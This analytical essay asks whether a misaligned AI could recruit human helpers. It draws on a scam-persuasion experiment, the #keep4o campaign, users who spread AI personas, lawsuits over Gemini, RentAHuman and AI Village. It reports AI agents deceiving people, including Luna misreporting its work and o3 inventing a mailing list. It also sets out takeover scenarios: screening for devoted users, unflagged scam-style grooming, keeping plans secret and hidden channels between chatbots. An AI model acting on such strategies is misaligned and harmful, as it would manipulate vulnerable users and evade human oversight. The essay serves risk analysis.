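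Like recruits, the victims make repeated sacrifices at the request of someone they know only through messages, but they believe they are investing for themselves. The gangs also drop anyone who seems poor, doubtful or slow to reply, so we can learn little from the victims about how most people would respond.

### A week of messages and one request

To test whether an AI could build this kind of trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers through a university and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a person from the university who had six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that posed as a person, such as a 31-year-old software engineer from Mumbai. Both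 followed an agenda the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

The researchers wrote software to make the AI seem human. It broke replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, kept summaries of earlier days, and sent a friendly message when a conversation lapsed. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew for lack of time or interest, leaving 22.

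At the end of the week, participants trusted the AI more than the human. The difference in overall trust was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.007), and it was clearest for emotional trust. Participants also rated the AI as more reliable, but that difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.076). They sent the AI 70 to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

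On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install an app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Real scammers use the same step to get victims onto a fake investment platform, but the app in the experiment was harmless and took a minute or two to install, so agreeing was only a small commitment.

Gressel and colleagues report no statistical test for this difference, and it is less certain than it looks. Both partners made a request to the same 22 people, so only those who agreed to one request and refused the other are evidence of a difference. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, another six agreed only to the AI's, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If one of the four refused the AI, the figure rises to 7%, and if all four did, to 18%. The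 partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle game from the human, and some people may have preferred the productivity app.

The human partners chatted as part of their jobs and may have tried less hard than the software, which revived every lapsed conversation. A gang member with months of practice might also have done better. Participants here had agreed to talk every day, whereas in Kalla's eight-week field experiment the chatbot could discuss its subject only when it came up. This experiment is fair evidence that an AI can earn a stranger's trust within a week. It is much weaker evidence that people will then do what the AI asks, and it doesn't test whether they would do anything difficult.

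### A year of diet and exercise

In a trial led by Nestoras Mathioudakis, 368 American adults tried to lose weight and exercise for a year, which takes far more effort than installing an app. All were overweight and had prediabetes, meaning that their blood sugar was high but not yet in the diabetic range. The researchers randomly referred them to either a remote programme with human coaches or an app called Sweetch, which came with a digital scale and had no human coach. Sweetch tracked weight and activity and sent notifications, which an algorithm adjusted to each user's responses. It did not converse with people as ChatGPT does.

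*Artificial intelligence in obesity management* reports that about the same share of each group had met the trial's health target after 12 months. To meet it, people had to stay below the diabetic range and either lose enough weight, combine a smaller loss with regular exercise, or lower their blood sugar by a set amount. The other figures in the table come from *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

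| Outcome | AI programme | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the health target | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Median weekly exercise | 211 minutes | 174 minutes |

More people completed the AI programme than the human-coached one, but it may have been easier to complete. App users could log in whenever they liked, while the human coaches held 16 weekly sessions followed by less frequent ones. The trial had no group without a programme, so it can't show how many people would have met the target unaided.

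*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) examined how 151 people in the AI group used the app. Half of them opened it on at least 98 days out of about 330. A quarter opened it on 34 days or fewer, and another quarter on at least 232. The odds of meeting the health target were about 2.6 times as high for the third who used the app most often as for the third who used it least often. The app didn't necessarily cause this difference, because motivated people may both open an app more and eat less.

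These people kept up a demanding effort for a year with guidance from an AI, which meets two of the three parts of committed action. Unlike recruits, who serve someone else's purpose, they had volunteered for a programme to protect their own health, and they could see on a scale whether the advice was working. The app had to help them remember and persist, while a recruiter would also have to give people a reason to start. Even when the reason is their own health, fewer than 1% of eligible adults join a diabetes prevention programme, according to Lalani and colleagues.

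The same techniques could help a recruiter whose helpers already believe in the cause. An app that gets people to walk after dinner could probably get some library volunteers to turn up on Saturdays, if they already wanted to volunteer.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people have campaigned for more than a year on behalf of an AI model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, an older model whose warmth many users loved. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that month. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks.

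Lai concludes that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. The evidence is a correlation between language about lost choice and language about rights in posts from only 381 accounts. OpenAI gave paying users the old model back within days.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners replied that free users couldn't choose it and that ChatGPT kept switching everyone else to GPT-5. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, gives figures for what people did.

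| Action | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Signed a petition, open since April 2025, to keep GPT-4o available | 23,930 |
| Signed a petition in 2026 to release the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to run it | 472 |
| Held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco on 28 February 2026 | Just over 30 |

The vigil drew about one person for every 800 signatures on the larger petition, though many signers presumably lived too far away to attend. Those who came brought hundreds of paper cranes and put up messages from users the model had helped. In July 2026 an alliance led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. A supporter published another proposal in October. By then the campaign had lasted 14 months, and 量子位 observes that its demands had shrunk from restoring the model to preserving it.

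People organised the #keep4o campaign themselves, and nothing about it required planning by GPT-4o. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) describes a global coalition of users and developers. For its most active members, the campaign came close to committed action because it was sustained, coordinated and time-consuming. But they wanted something for themselves, the return of a companion or a tool they relied on.

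A misaligned AI could still benefit from such a campaign, because almost any goal is easier to pursue if the AI stays in operation. Users who protest its retirement help it whether or not it asked them to. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez points out that future models will learn that the August 2025 campaign worked. They could also learn that the next campaign failed.

### Users who spread AI personas

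Lopez's account of users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in their chatbot describes chatbots taking a more active part. Almost nothing like it appeared before January 2025, and most cases began that April with GPT-4o. Lopez reconstructs a typical course, which varied a good deal from person to person:

| Month in 2025 | What users typically did |
|---|---|
| April | Reported that their chatbot had awakened |
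| May | Introduced the persona on Reddit, with a long manifesto it had written |
| June | Began a project with it, such as a forum, a website or a campaign for AI rights |
| July | Posted text written almost entirely by the AI, often across many forums |
| August | Began to drift back to their old interests |

Many projects helped the personas spread or survive. Users shared "seeds", prompts that evoke a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that let a particular persona resume in a new chat or on another company's model. Some wrote manifestos, partly hoping that developers would train future models on them. Others copied messages back and forth between two chatbots. In one exchange, the chatbots switched to an encoding that people can't read without a decoder, and Lopez suspects their users no longer knew what they were passing on.

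Nobody has counted the people who did this unpaid work, though some did it for months. The activity declined in August, probably because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Individual users had been recovering since the spring, most often after the AI produced a claim too obviously false to believe.

One commenter on the essay describes an episode that lasted from April to late June 2025. The commenter had set out to study AI personas, but came to believe that an AI was connected directly to their brain. They barely ate or slept, wrote blog posts about what they now call a basically impossible theory of physics, and recorded an angry podcast. All this took a great deal of effort, but it seems unlikely to have been useful to anyone trying to carry out a plan.

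Another commenter objects to the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who think a chatbot is a conscious being in trouble may spread its messages as humanitarian aid, which would be misguided but understandable. Lopez agrees that altruism played a part, but adds that the AI made people feel important. Either motive could sustain more work than a good argument about housing policy would, because the user believes that somebody depends on her.

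The personas had a lot in common, including an obsession with spirals, but the main themes seem to have arisen separately in most conversations. Some users were upset to find that others had "their" insights. A third commenter suggests that a seed may pass on very little information and merely trigger a state that the model could already enter. If so, thousands of people did similar things at about the same time because they were talking to copies of the same model. Lopez considers whether this was a deliberate first step towards an AI takeover, but thinks the behaviour most likely spread without a plan.

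### Allegations in court

Several American lawsuits allege that chatbots have influenced users in far more serious ways. In one, a father is suing Google over the suicide of his son, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, in October 2025. According to the complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), Gavalas began by using the chatbot Gemini for ordinary tasks such as help with writing. After two months of conversations, the complaint alleges, he scouted the site of a possible violent mission and then took his own life.

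El Diario de Sonora's *Padre demanda a Google tras suicidio de su hijo* (2026) describes a father's complaint, which says his son had come to see Gemini as his wife and believed it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In late September, the son allegedly went there armed to look for a truck that never came. Slovenske novice's *Ameriška družina toži Google zaradi napeljevanja sina k samomoru* adds the allegation that Gemini had invented such missions and urged him to carry them out to free it.

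These are the family's claims. Google says Gemini told Gavalas that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. The company also says it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but concedes that its models aren't perfect. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* listed the case as in its early stages in April 2026, before Google had filed an answer or any court had examined the evidence.

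An earlier case got further but also ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with different personalities, after her 14-year-old son fell in love with a chatbot and died by suicide. In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project welcomed a ruling that allowed the case to proceed. Futurism reports that the judge dismissed her claims that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if they were true. Character.AI later settled with the family, according to Slovenske novice.

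If the allegations about Gavalas are true, a chatbot got a man to take serious risks that he believed would benefit it. That would go well beyond anything participants did in the experiments. But the alleged mission achieved nothing, because the truck didn't exist and nobody else was involved. Gavalas was also in a severe crisis and needed help.

### One in a million

Average effects in experiments can hide rare cases of devotion. If an AI had a billion users and one in a million became devoted enough to make large sacrifices for it, there would be 1,000 such people. An experiment would need about three million participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

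The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but the campaign for GPT-4o gives some idea of scale. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users in 2025 at 190 million. The larger petition drew about one signature for every 8,000 of those users, and the vigil drew about one attendee for every six million. One in a million is not an absurd figure for an act that takes some effort. However, the vigil lasted only a few hours and involved nothing dangerous, so the rate for serious and lasting sacrifice could be much lower.

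The AI would also have to find its 1,000 people. If it had a test that picked out 99% of them but wrongly picked out 1% of everyone else, most of the people it selected would be ordinary users, and it would have to test them repeatedly.

| Tests passed | Devoted users remaining | Other users remaining | Share who are devoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 980 | 100,000 | 1% |
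| 3 | 970 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 4 | 961 | 10 | 99% |

Four tests would be enough if their errors were independent. That assumption is optimistic, because someone who gets a wrong result on one test may well get a wrong result on the next. The first test could search old conversations without anyone noticing. But if the second were a strange request, it would go to ten million ordinary people, and some of them would complain.

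Scammers avoid this problem by starting with harmless questions about a person's job, hobbies and family, and an AI could do the same. Companies' safety filters might not catch it. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days, through filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters correctly identified none of them, and the few messages they flagged were harmless, including a friendly joke that one filter labelled harassment. The filters checked individual messages for signs of abuse, but the early messages in these scams are friendly. Harmless questions can reveal that someone is lonely or trusting, but not whether she would risk her job. To learn that, the AI would eventually have to ask her for a bigger sacrifice.

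### From scattered users to a group

A thousand devoted users would not automatically form a group. If they were spread evenly among a billion users, a city with two million users would have only two of them, too few to organize much. Each might be attached to a different persona, with its own name and story about what it needed. Many would be ill, and their devotion could end when they recovered. Human movements keep members largely through friendships with other members, and someone who spends her evenings alone with a chatbot has no such friendships.

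Some of these obstacles are smaller online. The users in Lopez's account founded forums and chat groups where they met others like themselves, and their personas tended to support one another's plans. The users had also begun to carry messages between chatbots and save personas in files. They were already doing crude versions of three things an AI does in the most hostile of Lopez's scenarios. That AI is too weak to seize power, so it prepares the way for a successor by building a cult following, setting up secret channels of communication and getting its ideas into the next model's training data.

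They lacked a planner that remembered each of them and gave them tasks that fitted together. A misaligned model behind a popular assistant might be able to fill that role, since it would already be in contact with every user and could remember past chats. If separate copies of the model shared a goal, they might push their users in the same direction without communicating, much as copies of GPT-4o produced similar manifestos. But a job with several parts, unlike posting manifestos, needs someone to decide who does what and to notice when one person stops.

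The AI could also leave the organising to its users. The #keep4o campaigners had spokespeople, a press release and allies in another country, and most of what they did showed no sign of delusion. An AI that gained the trust of a few of their leaders would reach a group that could already work together. But the campaigners had come together to save GPT-4o, so the AI would have to convince them that anything else it asked them to do served that goal.

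## How many helpers an AI would need, and whether they must believe in it

Most people who work towards someone else's goals don't share them. A supermarket cashier turns up five days a week because the chain pays her, not because she cares about its market share. She counts as a recruit because she keeps working and her employer can rely on her, even though nobody had to convert her. If an AI could get help in the same way, the difficulty of turning strangers into believers would be much less reassuring.

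People might help an AI because they believe in it or its cause, because it pays them, because they depend on a service it provides, or because they don't know whom they are working for.

| Why they help | What it costs the AI | How long it lasts | If the task becomes risky or plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Months of attention, mostly to people who never commit | Possibly years, while the belief holds | They may accept great risks, or refuse because the task betrays the cause |
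| Pay | Wages and supervision | Until the money stops or a better job comes up | They ask for more, quit or report it |
| A useful service | Little, if they already use the AI | Until a rival is better | They have a reason to look away, since stopping would cost them the service |
| Not knowing | The normal price of the task, and the effort of hiding its purpose | Often a single task | They may not notice, but once they do, they have to decide whether to go on |

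### Working for an AI boss

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) can pay people to do things in the physical world. A reporter spent two days looking for work there and apparently earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent*, 2026).

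His luck was typical. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 job posts publicly visible on the site on 20 February. About a third came through channels built for software, though people can use those too. The median offer was $25 per worker. The median post drew 29 applications, but clients had filled very few of the 12,049 places. The paper gives the share as 0.8%, but its count of 295 filled places implies 2.4%.

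By October the site listed more than 800,000 profiles. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out that this number doesn't show how many people have earned anything. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* describes an analysis of 779 offers by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT. Clients had labelled 87% of the offers as coming from humans and 9% as coming from AI agents, but nobody outside the company can check the labels. None of four registered workers who spoke to the newspaper El País had received a job from an AI. One had accumulated three dollars and said that some clients had never paid him.

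*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) opens with a photograph of a person in Budapest holding a sign that reads "An AI hired me for this job". An artist, not an AI, had posted the job, and he paid $70 for two hours.

So plenty of people are willing to apply for work from an AI, but the site lacks real jobs and dependable clients. An AI with money could supply both. At $15 an hour, 50 full-time workers would cost about $1.6 million a year.

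Employing people takes more than money, though. The company Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to AI Directory, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers, and Andon Labs said Luna didn't tell applicants it was an AI. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reports. Luna also gave false accounts of what it had done, watched the staff and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026).

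One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts despite repeated warnings and extra training. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* says that Luna, the AI agent, first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs gave it more guidance. A human manager usually has a company that can enforce an employee's contract. An AI acting in secret would have no such company unless someone set one up for it, and its workers would have nobody to complain to if they weren't paid.

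Paid workers also have little reason to stay once a job becomes dangerous. The AI could offer more money, but so could a rival or the police.

### Volunteers at the AI Village

AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI models, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue a goal for days or weeks. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents raised $2,000 for charity in the first project. Three later projects, described in AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* and *Village Echoes*, required people to turn up somewhere. The summaries of the two 2026 projects may contain mistakes because AI models wrote them.

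| Project | What people did | What humans did for the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Story event, June 2025 | 23 came, against a target of 100 | Staff told the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park, and a volunteer hosted |
| Park clean-up, February 2026 | 13 signed up for two parks | One volunteer publicised it and brought a group of four |
| Showcase, June 2026 | Over 70 said they would come and 15 did | An experienced organiser signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the room |

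The 2025 agents sent eight emails to venues in 26 days. One agent, OpenAI's o3, made up a budget and a mailing list of 93 people, and the agents spent four days searching for the list. Two days before the event they still had no host, according to AI Digest. Larissa Schiavo then volunteered in reply to a post on Twitter. A year later she was the organiser assigned to the showcase, which makes her the clearest case of someone who helped the agents more than once.

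The 2026 agents were much more capable and produced a working website, printed signs and a detailed schedule, but fewer people came. Two events are too few to show a trend, however.

The clean-up came closest to recruiting people through belief. The agents' formal requests for human helpers got no reply, but their article about why parks stay dirty brought in at least one volunteer, and a woman called Alice liked the idea of people and AI improving a neighbourhood together. She brought her group and also cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative, although the agents had chosen parks in New York and San Francisco. An AI with a precise plan might find it hard to use a helper who does things it didn't ask for.

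All these people gave a few hours to a harmless purpose they knew about, and some probably came because an AI had organised it. They had no reason to worry about breaking the law or harming anyone, so the projects can't show how volunteers would respond to a request that looked wrong.

### Customers and unwitting helpers

An AI that provides a useful service hardly has to recruit anyone. Its users pay for it, give it access to their files and may protest if its developers withdraw it. Some users of GPT-4o did so because they relied on it for work. Suppose a firm has replaced half its accounts department with an AI agent and then notices some odd payments. Without the agent, the firm can't send out next month's invoices, so its managers have a strong reason to accept an innocent explanation for the payments.

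This dependence gets the agent only the help that comes with using the service. The firm may overlook the payments, but its managers won't run errands for the agent in their free time. If the agent asked them to, they could buy accounting software from someone else.

Other people may help an AI without knowing it. iProfesional reports that someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the town hall for ten minutes and filming it, though the RentAHuman post gave no purpose. Workers on RentAHuman also can't reliably tell whether a person is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of 303 posts were labelled "human", including those from accounts that appeared to be automated. In the romance-baiting experiment, nearly half the participants installed an app at the request of an AI they took for a person.

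If such a task turns out to be part of a crime, a helper's legal position depends on what she knew. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that the law calls someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime an "innocent agent" and generally doesn't hold her liable. But if she suspected something and chose not to ask, a court may count her wilful ignorance as guilt. So a helper who starts to have doubts has a good reason to stop, and possibly to go to the police. A small, ordinary task may never give her any doubts, which protects the AI.

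A helper who doesn't know the plan is also less useful. The AI Village agents once published the wrong address for Devoe Park in New York, three miles from the right one. A volunteer who knew she was going to clean Devoe Park could have looked it up, but someone who knew only the address would have gone to the wrong park and waited. An AI that doesn't tell its helpers the plan has to foresee such problems and do all the coordination itself, because the helpers can't correct a plan they don't know about.

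### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

How many helpers an AI needs depends on what it can do without them. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks AI systems might need only a few. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that AIs with roughly human abilities have joined forces against humanity, and asks whether they could win.

His answer rests on their numbers. He supposes that developers need about 10³⁰ computing operations to train the first such AI, and that each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second when it runs. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of

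10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years,

which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. That would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more. They wouldn't need to be cleverer than people, because a hostile workforce of that size with human skills would already be a threat to civilisation.

People could still turn off the servers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe from shutdown. Karnofsky sees providing this as the main job of human allies, who could hold property and computers that would look like anyone else's. He suggests that the AIs might win allies by manipulating them, threatening them, making them rich or sincerely promising to treat them well after a takeover. Hardly any of these methods require allies to believe in the AIs' cause. He also mentions helpers who don't know what they are part of.

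Karnofsky treats human allies as only one of several routes. The AIs might hide their activity on their own developer's servers, or deal with suppliers directly while posing as ordinary customers. He doesn't estimate how many allies they would need, though he speaks of "a few" in a version with very few AIs.

One published critique accepts that a takeover is plausible but questions whether hundreds of millions of AIs could quickly turn research into power. New products need physical prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and customers, which all take time and involve people. Organising a million new workers is also difficult, even if they are AIs. The critic expects rival states to be competing fiercely over chips and territory before such AIs exist, and to build fortified research sites with their own power supplies.

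If the critic is right about the pace, the AIs would depend on human cooperation for longer than Karnofsky's numbers suggest. But the fortified sites could also provide that cooperation. The critic imagines isolated staff with strongly nationalist views, and a misaligned AI at such a site could have well-paid helpers who mistakenly believed they were serving their country.

Karnofsky's argument is about what AIs could do if they worked together against people. He assumes that they would and leaves the reasons to later writing.

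### Fifty people who know

The fewer helpers a plan needs, the easier it is to keep secret. Suppose that 50 people know about a plan, and that each has a 2% chance of reporting it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The table compares this with other groups. It assumes that devoted helpers are a tenth as likely to report the plan, and that a helper who doesn't know about the plan has a 0.5% chance each year of noticing something and reporting it. All the rates are invented.

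| Helpers | Exposure within one year | Exposure within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who know the plan | 64% | 95% |
| 10 who know the plan | 18% | 45% |
| 5 who know the plan and 45 who don't | 28% | 62% |
| 50 devoted helpers who know the plan | 10% | 26% |

Keeping most helpers uninformed cuts the first-year risk by more than half. The 45 uninformed helpers still account for most of the remaining risk, so the AI would do better to manage without them.

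Devoted helpers may not be discreet, though devotion looks almost as useful as having only a handful of helpers. The users who spread AI personas did so on public forums, and the campaigners for GPT-4o issued a press release. People who think they have found something important often want to tell others, so a devoted helper might expose the AI without meaning to, for example by telling her sister about it.

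The calculation also depends on the helpers acting independently. If all 50 belonged to one close group and always decided together, the chance of exposure in a year would be only 2%. But one person's doubts could spread to the rest and make each of them more likely to talk. Turnover would also raise the risk of exposure. If 25 of the 50 left during the year and the AI replaced them, 75 people would know by the end of the year, and those who had left might have less reason to keep quiet.

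Reporting a plan doesn't always expose it, since the police may not believe the report. But a plan can also be discovered without a report, through a careless payment or a developer's search of its logs.

### If AI could do the work itself

People who want to seize power have always needed help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce. Someone staging a coup has to persuade soldiers to cooperate, and in established democracies soldiers usually stay loyal to the constitution. *AI-Enabled Coups* calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history.

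Advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Forethought is mainly concerned with a human leader whose AI workforce obeys only him. Such a leader wouldn't have to win over an army or keep thousands of officials loyal, and strikes would lose much of their force. Fewer people would be in a position to expose him. Forethought notes that building a private military force today takes so many people and so much time that keeping it secret is virtually impossible.

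The same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI, which could rely on copies of itself instead of the followers a human conspirator needs. Forethought also considers a case that combines the two dangers, in which a leader stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take power themselves. Until then, he would unknowingly be the kind of ambitious human proxy that some writers on AI risk imagine.

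Replacing human helpers with AI would make recruitment less important without making any particular person easier to recruit. Suppose one in every 100 people an AI approaches agrees to help. If its plan needs 500 people, it has to approach 50,000, and some of them will surely tell someone. If AI labour reduces the number needed to five, it has to approach only 500, which makes the plan much easier to carry out.

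If AI labour could replace everyone, even complete failure at recruitment wouldn't stop the plan. Let *a* be the probability that an AI could do all the necessary work itself, and *r* the probability that it could recruit enough people if it had to. The probability that it gets the work done one way or the other is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

| Chance that AI can do all the work (*a*) | Total if *r* is 5% | Total if *r* is 10% |
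|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 91% |

When the AI can't replace anyone, doubling its chance of recruiting enough people doubles its total chance of success. When it can probably replace everyone, the same doubling adds only half a percentage point, so measures that only made people harder to persuade would do little to reduce the risk. Forethought's recommendations mostly concern the AI systems themselves, and include training AI to obey the law, checking it for hidden loyalties and preventing any one person from commanding too many military systems.

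Forethought's scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and most of them require governments or armies to have put it in charge of important work. Physical labour also has to become cheap. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1. At $18, a robot that could do everything a person can would still cost more than someone paid $15 an hour, but it would not refuse out of conscience or tell a relative about the work.
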